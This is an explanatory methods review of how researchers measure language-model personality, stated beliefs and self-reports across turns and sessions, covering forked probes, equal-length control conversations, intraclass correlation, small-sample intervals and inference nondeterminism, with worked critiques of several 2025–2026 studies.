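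Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of tests called PERSIST in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. They gave models 71 statements from two questionnaires, using a hundred paraphrases of each, and measured how much the score for a statement varied between runs. Conversation history greatly increased this variation in the nineteen models with fewer than 50 billion weights but reduced it in the four larger models.

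Much of the disagreement is about which models the researchers tested. The paraphrasing test in *CAPE* is the closest match to the one in PERSIST, and its results for the three Llama models follow a similar pattern:

| Items with the same score in all three runs | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54.2% | 63.3% |

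The smallest model got slightly worse and the two large ones improved. Most of the models in the PERSIST comparison were small, but Llama 3.1 8B was the only model in *CAPE* whose name gives a size below 50 billion parameters. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also became less consistent in the paraphrasing test, falling from 71.7% to 60.0%.

The histories also differed. Sandhan and colleagues used the same question order in all three runs, so each run had a similar history at every point, which leads to similar answers. In PERSIST, the paraphrases gave each run a differently worded history, so a small early difference could affect everything after it. Tosato and colleagues also shuffled the questions into 250 different orders with the history in context. Order alone changed the scores a lot, and even models with over 400 billion weights had standard deviations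 above 0.3 on a five-point scale. All this was at temperature 0, where random token sampling adds almost no variation.

High agreement between runs with a fixed order can be misleading, because a model that gave its first answer and then copied it 119 times would agree with itself perfectly. Adding the history also changed the scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo mostly became more consistent between runs, but they also had the largest changes in personality profile.

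The studies differ in other ways, including the questionnaires, the number of runs and the measure of consistency. Measuring how much question order contributes would require testing the same models with fixed and shuffled questions, each with and without history. The condition with shuffled questions and no history would also check the set-up. Tosato and colleagues point out that shuffling can only matter when the history is in context, so if it changes the scores in this condition, earlier answers are probably leaking into the context.

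### Stated beliefs and behaviour as the context grows

A conversation changes between measurements even if the researcher asks nothing. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each model answered a question, did a long task and then answered the same question again. The tasks about safety and moral dilemmas were a debate with another model and ten rounds of persuasion by another model. The tasks about politics were reading up to 80,000 words and doing research on the web.

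The researchers measured the model's stated beliefs and its behaviour. For stated beliefs, they had the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. For behaviour, they gave it a task and a set of tools, where each option implied a position. For example, a model could express support for veganism by choosing the supporting statement or by booking a vegan restaurant. Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged which position the action implied.

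| Model and task | Stated belief changed | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5, persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, persuasion with facts | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5, research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

In the debates and persuasion, GPT-5's stated beliefs changed more often than its behaviour, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 4. Asking only for opinions would have suggested that GPT-5 was more than twice as easy to influence in a debate as Claude Sonnet 4, although the two models' behaviour changed equally often. During persuasion, stated beliefs changed mostly in the first few rounds, while changes in behaviour kept growing up to the tenth. A study that stopped after two rounds would have missed much of the change in behaviour.

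Geng and colleagues also tested which part of the reading material was responsible for the changed answers. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its answer in 90% of cases. It still did so in 83% to 90% of cases when they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each political question. When it received only the fifty most relevant sentences, its answers also changed in 90% of cases. Either the most relevant sentences or the rest of the text seems to be enough to change Grok 4's answers, so Geng and colleagues go a little too far for this model when they infer that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information.

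All the percentages compare a model that has just done a task with the same model in an empty context. No comparison used an equally long task on an unrelated subject, so some answers might have changed after any long conversation. Others might have changed by chance when the researchers repeated the question. The larger effects are unlikely to be chance alone, but a figure like GPT-5's 1.7% after research is hard to interpret without knowing how often its answers change without the task.

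### Asking on a fork

A researcher can ask test questions without adding them to the conversation by using a fork, which is a copy of the conversation made at a chosen turn. Making a fork is simple because the software sends the model the whole context with every request. For example, the researcher sends the transcript up to turn 10 with a test question at the end, records the reply and discards the copy. Unlike a psychologist studying people, the researcher can then continue the original conversation from turn 10 without the question in its context.

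For a twenty-item questionnaire, the researcher forks the conversation twenty times at the same turn and asks one item in each fork, so that the answer to one item can't affect the answer to another. Each fork has to include everything in the original context, such as retained reasoning and memory notes. Forking only adds a message at the end, so it avoids the problems that editing earlier turns causes with preserved reasoning on the newest Claude models.

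If the items have to come in sequence, perhaps because the study is about how a model fills in a whole questionnaire, their order should be randomized separately for each conversation. This keeps an item from always following the same neighbours, though earlier answers can still affect later ones. If "I feel calm" always came first, its answer could shift the other nineteen in the same direction in every run, and repeating the questionnaire in that order would not reveal the effect.

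*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used forks to test whether long programming sessions change how models talk about themselves. Three people donated real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In a method they call snapshot-then-probe, the researchers forked the main session, which had 9,643 turns, at twelve points and asked a question on each fork, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Another model scored the answers from 0, for a preference stated without hedging, to 3, for the usual disclaimer that an assistant has no preferences. About halfway through the session, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

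One of their experiments illustrates why test questions should stay out of the main conversation. They inserted a short reminder that the model is an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, and an example of a brief reply. Sonnet 4.5's answers immediately rose to the top of the scale and were still there twenty turns later. This is an extreme case because the reminder more or less dictated the answers, but an ordinary test question and the model's reply also stay in the transcript, where they could influence later answers.

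Asking a question in a fork keeps it from affecting the original conversation, but the question's wording still affects the answer. Ding and colleagues began each question with a sentence asking the model to set the coding task aside for a moment. When they removed that sentence, Sonnet 4.5's mean score late in the session rose from 0.66 to 0.92. Both scores are below the 1.47 it scored after meaningless filler text, so the session still seems to have had an effect. However, the questions asked after the filler text included the introductory sentence, so the comparison with 0.92 is only approximate.

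### A control conversation of equal length

Long contexts can change a model's replies whatever they are about. Suppose a model's anxiety score is 30 at the start and 42 after forty messages about a car accident. If the score is 38 after forty messages about kitchen tiles, then only 4 of the 12 points can be put down to the accident. At each turn t, the researcher needs the difference

$$D_t = \text{mean score after the test conversation} - \text{mean score after the control}$$

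with the same questions, the same wording and the same length of context on both sides.

Ding and colleagues used filler text as long as the session text and subtracted in the other direction, so a positive gap means less typical assistant behaviour after the session than after the filler. Late in the main session, the gap on five questions about programming and the model itself was at least 0.30 in 17 of 23 models. Models from the same company can differ a lot, as the gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.05 for Claude Opus 4.1. As a further control, the researchers asked 22 models plain factual questions, such as 7 times 8, and the gap was zero in 21 of them.

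The filler has the right length, but it is a weak control in one respect because it isn't a meaningful conversation. Any friendly, meaningful conversation might produce the same gap. An equally long session on another subject, in a plainer style, would be a better comparison.

The other models in the study had also not taken part in the sessions. GPT-5, for example, received a transcript in which Claude had written the assistant's turns, so its gap of 0.28 measures how it continues another model's conversation. That is a real effect of context, but GPT-5 might change more, less or differently over thousands of turns of its own.

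### Measuring at several turns

A single late measurement cannot show whether a change built up slowly or was there from the start, so Ding and colleagues forked the early part of the main session at eight points, from turn 1 to turn 1,500.

| Gap from filler text | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Turn 25 | Turn 100 | Turn 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
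| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

Most of the change that the paper calls "persona drift" was already present at turn 1 in Sonnet 4.5, and hours of work added little. Sonnet 4.6 comes closer to the usual idea of drift, since its gap appeared somewhere between turns 5 and 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear change. With only one measurement, at turn 1,000, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 would have looked almost the same.

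Measurements at several turns are not several conversations. Forks of one session share its history, so they cannot replace independent runs.

In long sessions, researchers also need to know when the software compacts the context into a summary, because compaction might undo the change if it depended on the exact words of earlier turns. Ding and colleagues made twenty comparisons of the gap before and after compaction, five in each of four Claude models. The gap grew about as often as it shrank, and no model returned to normal after all five compactions, so compaction did not reliably reset the models.

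It is less clear why the gap appears after the compaction. The summary may have preserved the tone of the session or facts that encourage a personal answer. But the listed positions mean the later fork could come up to a hundred turns after the compaction, and the early measurements suggest that this is more than enough new text to bring the gap back in three of the four models. To find out what the summary carries over, a researcher would have to fork before the next turn and compare the result with one from a neutral summary of the same length.

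## Running enough conversations and counting them correctly

Twenty answers from one conversation all depend on what happened early in it, whether the researcher collected them one after another or from separate copies of the conversation. Suppose a researcher wants to know how gloomy a model becomes after a user describes a car accident. The model might open one run with "That sounds terrifying" and another with "Glad you're safe, let's sort out the insurance". If the first run then produces twenty gloomy replies, that one random opening may have caused them all.

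Lin compares forty answers from one session to a reading experiment in which one person reads forty sentences. The answers are repeated observations of a single session, just as the readings are repeated observations of a single reader. Analysing them as if they were independent is pseudoreplication, which makes results look more certain than they are.

### How much one conversation is worth

Suppose a researcher runs k conversations and measures a score m times in each. Conversations differ in their average score, with variance σ_b². Within each conversation, scores also vary around that average, with variance σ_w². The intraclass correlation r is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between conversations:

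$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

If r is 0, two scores from the same conversation are no more alike than two scores from different conversations. If r is 1, all the scores in a conversation are the same, so scores after the first add no information.

Writing σ² for the total variance, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{km} = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\big[1 + (m-1)r\big]$$

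Independent measurements would give σ²/km, so the bracket is the price of measuring the same conversation repeatedly. Dividing the number of measurements by it gives the effective sample size, which is how many independent measurements would estimate the mean equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

For a single conversation, this number approaches 1/r as m grows and never exceeds it. If r is 0.5, ten measurements are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under 2.

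Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, found that repeating a judgement can add little information. They had seven open models each judge ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question was correct. The repeated judgements shared a question rather than a conversation, but the same calculation applies to both. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeated judgements (r) was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For one model, they calculated that twenty judgements instead of ten would raise the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

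There is no standard value of r. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found values from 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated attempts at the same programming problem. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, r ranged from near zero to 0.31 for repeated trials of the same scenario.

A researcher can't estimate r from a single conversation. If a random opening raises every score in the conversation by 5 points, the spread of the scores stays the same, and nothing in the transcript shows that the average is unusual. The researcher can therefore estimate σ_w² but not σ_b². Estimating σ_b² requires at least two conversations, and an estimate from only two will be very rough because it is based on a single difference.

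The right margin of error also depends on what the claim is about. Zhou and colleagues ran sixteen models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Treating all the runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems only. Similarly, a hundred forks at turn 10 of one transcript can show very precisely how a model answers at that point, but they provide little evidence about turn 10 of other conversations.

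### Personas over eighteen turns

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, ran enough conversations to estimate both kinds of variation. They gave seven models either no persona or the persona of an adult with high, moderate or low symptoms of ADHD, and worded each persona in three ways. The models then filled in a twelve-item ADHD questionnaire about themselves, with totals from 0 to 36. Three of the models also served as observers, rating what the personas had written without seeing the instructions.

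The first experiment had 3,473 single-turn conversations in which the model described a typical workday. The choice of persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% in observer ratings. Model and wording accounted for small shares, leaving 6.8% of the variance in self-reports and 7.2% in observer ratings. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues treat this remainder as evidence of strong stability between conversations.

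However, the percentages depend on how different the personas are. The average self-report was 1.2 for the low persona and 29.0 for the high one, and almost any variation between runs looks small next to a gap that large. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) warns of a similar problem in tests of AI agents, where pooling tasks with different average scores inflates the intraclass correlation. The standard deviations are more informative. They were 2.6 points for the high persona and 4.0 for the moderate one, including differences between models and wordings.

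The first experiment has only one self-report per conversation, so it can't separate σ_b² from σ_w². The second can, because the researchers took measurements at turns 6, 12 and 18. It had 1,370 conversations of eighteen turns, in which a neutral partner asked simple follow-up questions.

| Source of variance | Self-reports | Observer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 90.83% | 80.33% |
| Conversation | 5.47% | 5.72% |
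| Residual (variation within a conversation) | 2.58% | 6.88% |
| Wording of the persona | 0.69% | 1.76% |
| Model | 0.43% | 3.98% |
| Turn | 0.00% | 1.32% |

To find r for conversations held under the same conditions, we leave out persona, turn, model and wording:

$$r_{\text{self}} = \frac{5.47}{5.47 + 2.58} = 0.68, \qquad r_{\text{observer}} = \frac{5.72}{5.72 + 6.88} = 0.45$$

Each conversation had eighteen turns but was measured only three times, so m is 3. One conversation therefore counts as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.68), or 1.27, independent self-reports and 3/(1 + 2 × 0.45), or 1.58, independent observer ratings. With no missing data, the 4,110 self-reports would count as about 1,740 independent ones. No matter how many times it was measured, one conversation would count as no more than about 1.5 independent self-reports or 2.2 independent observer ratings.

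These values of r are approximate because the statistical model makes a single adjustment for each prompt wording, but the effect of the wording depended on the persona. At turn 6, the moderate persona's self-report averaged 12.5 with one wording and 19.5 with another, while the high persona's averages for the same two wordings were 29.9 and 27.8. The model's estimate of the differences between conversations probably includes some of this variation, so r may well be lower than 0.68 for repeated runs of one model with one persona and one wording.

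The formula also helps in planning a study. Suppose a researcher can afford sixty self-reports and r is 0.68:

| Design | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 conversation, 60 measurements | 1.5 |
| 3 conversations, 20 measurements each | 4.3 |
| 20 conversations, 3 measurements each | 25.4 |
| 60 conversations, 1 measurement each | 60 |

The last design is best if conversations cost nothing, but a long conversation can cost much more than one extra question. Zhou and colleagues give a rule for dividing a budget between problems and runs. Applied to conversations, with C as the cost of holding one and c as the cost of a measurement, the best number of measurements per conversation is

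$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{1-r}{r} \cdot \frac{C}{c}}$$

If a conversation takes eighteen times as many resources as a measurement and r is 0.68, m* is 2.9, so three measurements per conversation would be about right.

A high r helps when a study measures how scores change during a conversation. Anything that raises all the scores in a conversation equally cancels out when the researcher subtracts an early score from a late one. The variance of this difference is 2σ²(1 − r), compared with 2σ² if the early and late scores come from different conversations. When r is 0.68, the first variance is about a third of the second. The study still needs many conversations, because scores may change differently from one conversation to another.

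Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found very different changes in the two kinds of score:

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |

Self-reports held steady, while observer ratings fell for the moderate and high personas. With about 400 conversations for the high persona, its fall of 3.5 points is far too large to be chance. A researcher who ran only one conversation could easily have missed it, because individual ratings at turn 18 had a standard deviation of 3.9. The high persona's ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 but by only 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

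The steady self-reports are weaker evidence of a stable persona than they seem, because the models had the persona description in their instructions when they filled in the questionnaire. A model told "you are easily distracted" can report being easily distracted at turn 18 regardless of how it has behaved since turn 6.

The fall in observer ratings also has several possible explanations. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues mention that the conversation may have drifted to topics that gave less opportunity to express the persona, and that the neutral partner did little to elicit it. Each rating also covered all the text so far, and the observers may judge long texts differently. Agreement among the observers, measured by intraclass correlation, dropped from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Five psychologists closely agreed with the observers' average ratings, but they checked only twenty of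 the workday descriptions.

Researchers can avoid complicated statistics by averaging the measurements within each conversation and analysing the averages. Lin notes that when every conversation has the same number of measurements, this is equivalent to methods that model each answer separately.

### What small counts can establish

Many findings are counts, such as the number of sessions in which a model said it was sad. If this happened in all k sessions, the true rate could still be well below 100%. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the rate p at which k out of k would happen only 2.5% of the time:

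$$p^k = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/k}$$

The remaining 2.5% belongs to the upper end of the interval.

| Sessions with the effect | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 of 3 | 29.2% to 100% |
| 5 of 5 | 47.8% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 83.2% to 100% |
| 15 of 20 | 50.9% to 91.3% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 16.8% |

A behaviour seen in a single session could occur in only one session out of forty. Seeing it in twenty out of twenty sessions rules out rates below about 83%. Only independent sessions count, so a model that calls itself sad in all twenty turns of one conversation has done so in one session out of one.

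The usual textbook interval doesn't work when the observed rate is 100%. Its standard error, √(p(1 − p)/k), is then zero, so the interval for 20 of 20 would run from 100% to 100%. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the data, has the same problem because every new sample is also 20 of 20. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against both methods for small evaluations and recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited conventional ones.

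To show that a text caused the behaviour, researchers also need to run sessions without it. Suppose a model sounds anxious in all three sessions with a trauma story and in none of three with a neutral text. If the story made no difference, the three anxious sessions could fall among the six in twenty equally likely ways. Two of these put all three in the same group, so a split this clear would happen by chance 10% of the time. With four sessions in each group, the chance falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%.

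For scores, Lin suggests running sessions until the confidence interval reaches a width chosen in advance, for example 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. This takes about 24 sessions if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 96 if the standard deviation is 1.

### Test-retest reliability in people and models

Psychologists check a questionnaire's reliability by giving it to the same people twice and correlating the two sets of scores. The correlation is high if the people who score high the first time also score high the second time. In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), sixty people took several personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. The correlations ranged from 0.716 to 0.931.

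Wang and colleagues then ran the questionnaires a hundred times on each of four models and calculated the mean and variance of each model's scores. They concluded that the models were far less stable than the people. But a correlation compares the variation within people to the differences between them, while the variance of one model's scores measures only the variation within that model.

To compare people with the models, we have to convert the correlation between people's scores on different occasions into a variance. If people's scores have standard deviation s and this correlation is ρ, a person's score varies around their own average with a variance of about s²(1 − ρ). For conscientiousness, the correlation was 0.837. If we assume a standard deviation of 8 points on this scale, which runs from 12 to 60, the variance within a person is 64 × 0.163, or 10.4. GPT-4o's variance on the same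 scale was 1.4, and that of Llama 3.1 8B, the least stable model overall, was 8.9. On this assumption, both models varied less than a typical person.

A person can change in two weeks, so a high correlation between tests taken two weeks apart is evidence that the trait lasts. For a model with fixed weights, two new conversations started two weeks apart are no different from two started in the same second. Lin therefore interprets repeated runs of such a model as a measure of how much its responses vary, not of whether a trait is stable over time. Waiting between runs matters only if something changes in the meantime, such as the model version.

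Few researchers had studied how stable language models are over time. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) used the two-occasion design to do so in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*. They gave a set of questionnaires to GPT-3 on 9 and 14 December 2022, and to six other models on 24 and 29 June 2024. They typically asked the models to pretend to be human, and they report that no model was updated between its two tests.

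Agreement between the two occasions ranged from worse than chance to perfect. GPT-4's agreement was negative on seven of the 21 scales, while Llama 3's reached 0.97 on some. The paper's subtitle includes the phrase "limited temporal stability", but if the models did not change, the five days between tests had no effect. The disagreements show how much two runs can differ, but two runs per model are too few to estimate this variation well.

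Their measure of agreement can also fail when a model is perfectly consistent. On one scale, GPT-3 gave every item the same answer on each occasion. The coefficient requires some variation between items, so the researchers could not calculate it.

### Why temperature 0 does not replace repeated runs

A single run may not be enough even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token and every run should be identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models can still give different replies to the same request at this setting. According to msuiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, the company's researchers sent 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen3 model and got 80 different outputs, all of which matched for the first 102 tokens.

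The differences come from rounding. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can affect which one the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of chips matter too. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because one changed token early in the response can lead to a different line of reasoning.

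Even if the software were perfectly repeatable, twenty runs at temperature 0 would contain no more information than one. Suppose that, under ordinary sampling, a model rates "I am tense" as 3 with a probability of 40%, as 2 with 35% and as 1 with 25%, for an average of 2.15. At temperature 0 it answers 3 every time, so a researcher who ran it twenty times would count 20 of 20. Using the table of intervals, the researcher would then infer a rate of at least 83% for an answer that ordinary users get 40% of the time.

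A researcher's own software can produce the same kind of false repeat by storing a reply and returning it for every identical request. Lin recommends turning off this caching or adding a unique identifier to each request.

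## Testing whether the behaviour recurs in other conversations

Running one prompt in a thousand fresh sessions shows precisely how a model responds to that prompt, but not how it responds to the same request worded differently, written in Russian, or sent by a user it has notes about. When researchers say that a behaviour recurs, they are making a claim about a range of conversations, but their evidence covers only the kinds they sampled.

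The formula for repeated measurements in one conversation also applies to repeated sessions with one wording. Suppose average scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, and scores from sessions with the same wording vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. A hundred sessions with one wording then give a standard error of 3.0, while ten sessions with each of ten wordings give 1.0. A researcher who used only one wording would report a standard error of 0.4, because they couldn't measure the variation between wordings.

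Averaging results over wordings makes sense because a request can be phrased in thousands of nearly equivalent ways. There are far fewer languages, products and model versions, and readers usually care how they differ, so it is better to report results for each one separately.

*Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of psychological tests on language models, found that some models have reproducible personality patterns under specific prompts but vary a lot across tasks and settings. Studies often test some of these conditions thoroughly and others hardly at all. For *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) gave eleven psychological questionnaires to 22 models, with three runs at each of several temperature settings. But they used only Russian and a single prompt, chosen because it produced the fewest refusals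 and the most valid answers.

Fedorinina and colleagues found that scores varied most between runs on the anxiety and depression scales and least on the personality scales. However, they measured variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which becomes very large when the mean is close to zero. The scores 0, 0 and 1 have the same standard deviation as 50, 50 and 51, but the measure gives 173% for the first set and 1% for the second. They acknowledge that some of their largest values come from scales with very low scores, though they think these values also reflect real variation.

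### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) varied the conversations much more deliberately. In a protocol called PsAIch, they addressed chatbots as psychotherapy clients and asked about their past, fears and relationships. Gemini compared its training on text to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and described later training as strict parenting. ChatGPT and Grok gave similar but less dramatic accounts. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

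The researchers then ran 525 sessions to find out what these accounts depend on. They used five products (ChatGPT Instant and Thinking, Grok Expert and Fast, and Gemini Flash) through the public chat apps, with memory and personalisation switched off. Each condition had 25 sessions, five per product.

| Experiment | Sessions | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| History | 200 | One continuous chat or a new chat for every question; therapy or ordinary interview; warm or neutral tone |
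| Interruption | 100 | No interruption, a neutral summary, an instruction to ignore earlier answers, or a correction |
| Expression | 125 | Ordinary therapy, a ban on words about training, third person only, permission to reject talk of feelings, or a performance review |
| Therapist style | 100 | Warm, neutral, cognitive therapy, or boundary-setting |

The researchers coded every answer for eleven themes without seeing the condition labels. The themes included shame, fear of replacement, pressure from evaluation, and limits on what the model may do. Their main measure was the number of themes that appeared in a session.

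### What a reset leaves in the context

In the history experiment, half the sessions were single conversations with eleven open questions and two unrelated tasks. In the other half, each of these thirteen prompts went into a new chat, so one session consisted of thirteen chats.

Every new chat still contained the set-up and the current question. In the warm therapy version, the set-up cast the model as the client and the user as the therapist. It included an instruction to answer in eight to twelve first-person sentences and a promise to help the model feel "safe, supported, and heard". The question might be what the model's "inner critic" says. The reset removed only the earlier questions and answers, so it can't show whether models would bring up these themes without being asked.

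The eleventh question asked the model to go back to "the earlier conversation" and name the themes that kept repeating. In a new chat, where there was no earlier conversation, the answers still contained 75.2% as many themes as those given with the full history, so the set-up and the question must have been enough to produce most of them.

Over the whole session, the difference between full history and reset was g = 0.13 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.41), where g is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. Khadangi and colleagues also stress that the two conditions began at the same level, with an average of 2.33 themes in the first answer. But both contexts contain the same set-up and question at that point, so the expected difference is zero whatever effect history has later. The average of 2.33 is more informative, because it means the themes appear before there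 is any history.

History did make a difference as the conversation went on. From the first question to the tenth, the number of themes rose by 0.044 per question with the full history and fell by 0.037 per question in the new chats. Separate chats can't affect one another, so the fall must come from the questions themselves. Compared with this baseline, history added 0.081 themes per question (interval 0.044 to 0.118), or about 0.7 of a theme between the first question and the tenth. The effect of history on the whole-session count was clearly positive for Grok Fast, but the intervals for the other four products included zero.

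These results are evidence of recurrence, not of carry-over, because with memory off nothing from one chat could reach the next.

### When a difference is not significant

The P value for the history result was 0.36, meaning that if history had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up 36% of the time. A real effect can easily give the same P value in a study too small to detect it, so this result is not evidence that history has no effect.

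To argue that two conditions are practically equal, a researcher chooses an equivalence margin δ, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The data then have to rule out larger differences in both directions. This takes two one-sided tests, and at the usual 5% level both of these ratios must exceed 1.645:

$$\frac{\delta - g}{SE} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\delta + g}{SE}$$

The interval is 0.56 wide, which equals 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error (SE) is 0.143. Since g is positive, the first ratio is the harder one to satisfy.

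| Margin δ | (δ − g)/SE | P | Equivalence shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.59 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 0.12 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.31 | No |

Khadangi and colleagues report the first two results, and the third follows from their interval of −0.15 to 0.41. The interval supports the same conclusion without any tests, because it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 but not between −0.2 and 0.2.

A margin of 0.5 is too generous here. In the same experiment, therapy framing raised the number of themes by g = 0.50 compared with an ordinary interview, and the researchers treat this as a real effect. With a margin that wide, history could matter almost as much as therapy framing and still count as making no difference. A margin of 0.2 would be more convincing, but it needs a much larger study. If the true difference is zero, the number of sessions per condition for an 80% chance of showing equivalence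 is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 430$$

The experiment had 100.

The paper also gives a Bayes factor of 9.2, meaning that the data are 9.2 times as likely if the difference is exactly zero as under the alternative. That alternative allows for many large effects, which the data rule out, but small effects remain possible, and the estimate of 0.13 is closer to 0.2 than to zero.

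### Therapist style and anxiety scores

Each conversation in the therapist-style experiment ended with the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire. Scores range from 0 to 21, and in people a score of 10 or more counts as moderate or severe anxiety.

| Style | Mean GAD-7 | Moderate or severe | Emotional themes per answer | Technical themes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 13.1 | 80% | 1.78 | 1.99 |
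| Cognitive therapy | 14.0 | 96% | 2.39 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% | 0.40 | 2.54 |
| Boundary-setting | 0.00 | 0% | 0.27 | 2.74 |

In one boundary-setting session, the model declined to answer the items, and that session is not in the scores. The models correctly named the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognising the test cannot explain the difference.

A researcher would report that chatbots give anxious answers after using only the warm prompt, but not after using only the neutral one. Averaging the four styles gives 6.8, a mild score that isn't typical of any of them. The groups are small, and 0 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

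The cause of the contrast is harder to identify because the prompts differed in more than style. The warm and cognitive prompts made the model a client, while the neutral one made it a "respondent" and told it not to add narrative. The boundary-setting prompt told the model that if describing feelings would be misleading, it should say so and describe its functional constraints instead. In the cognitive condition, the model had to look for a "global negative belief" in each of its thirteen answers, and all of this was in the context when the questionnaire began.

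The history experiment varied role and tone separately. Therapy framing increased the number of themes, while a warm tone slightly reduced it (g = −0.27, interval −0.55 to 0.01). This suggests that the client role mattered more than the warmth. But the experiment did not include the GAD-7, so we cannot extend this finding, or the small effect of removing history, to anxiety scores. All 100 GAD-7 totals in the controlled experiments came at the end of a long conversation.

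Scores also depended on how the questionnaire was presented. In the study's first phase, before the controlled experiments, ChatGPT's Extended Thinking mode scored 12 on the GAD-7 when given one item at a time and 0 when given the whole questionnaire at once. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 15 when given one item at a time and 19 when given the whole questionnaire.

### Two readings of the recurring themes

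Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a pattern in their output organised around training, evaluation and constraint and expressed in emotional or technical language depending on the conversation. They do not claim that the models suffer. They argue that a therapy script cannot explain the pattern because the themes also appeared in a workplace performance review, where the estimated count was higher than in therapy, though the interval included zero (g = 0.41, interval −0.15 to 0.97). When a prompt banned words such as "training" and "developers", explicit talk of training fell from 17.1% to 1.1% of answers. Shame still appeared in 44% of answers, although the total number of themes fell a lot (g = −1.05).

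A sceptic would argue that the part that recurs across all the interviews is mostly factual description, and that the emotional part appears when the prompt invites it. All of the interviews ask a chatbot about its origins, purpose, failures or evaluators. Companies do train, evaluate and restrict chatbots, so accurate answers would contain many of the same themes. The performance review asked what failures the model worried about and how it handled pressure. The question about how the model relates to "the people who evaluate or rely on you" produced the most themes, about 4.5 per answer. When the instructions asked for unemotional language in the third person, shame no longer appeared in any of the 175 answers, while limits and constraints still appeared in 99%.

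The sceptical reading explains most of the results, including those in the table above. It doesn't fully explain why Gemini talked more about shame and Grok more about evaluation and vigilance when both answered the same questions. These differences probably reflect something about each model's training, but that is a much narrower claim than saying all the models share a schema.

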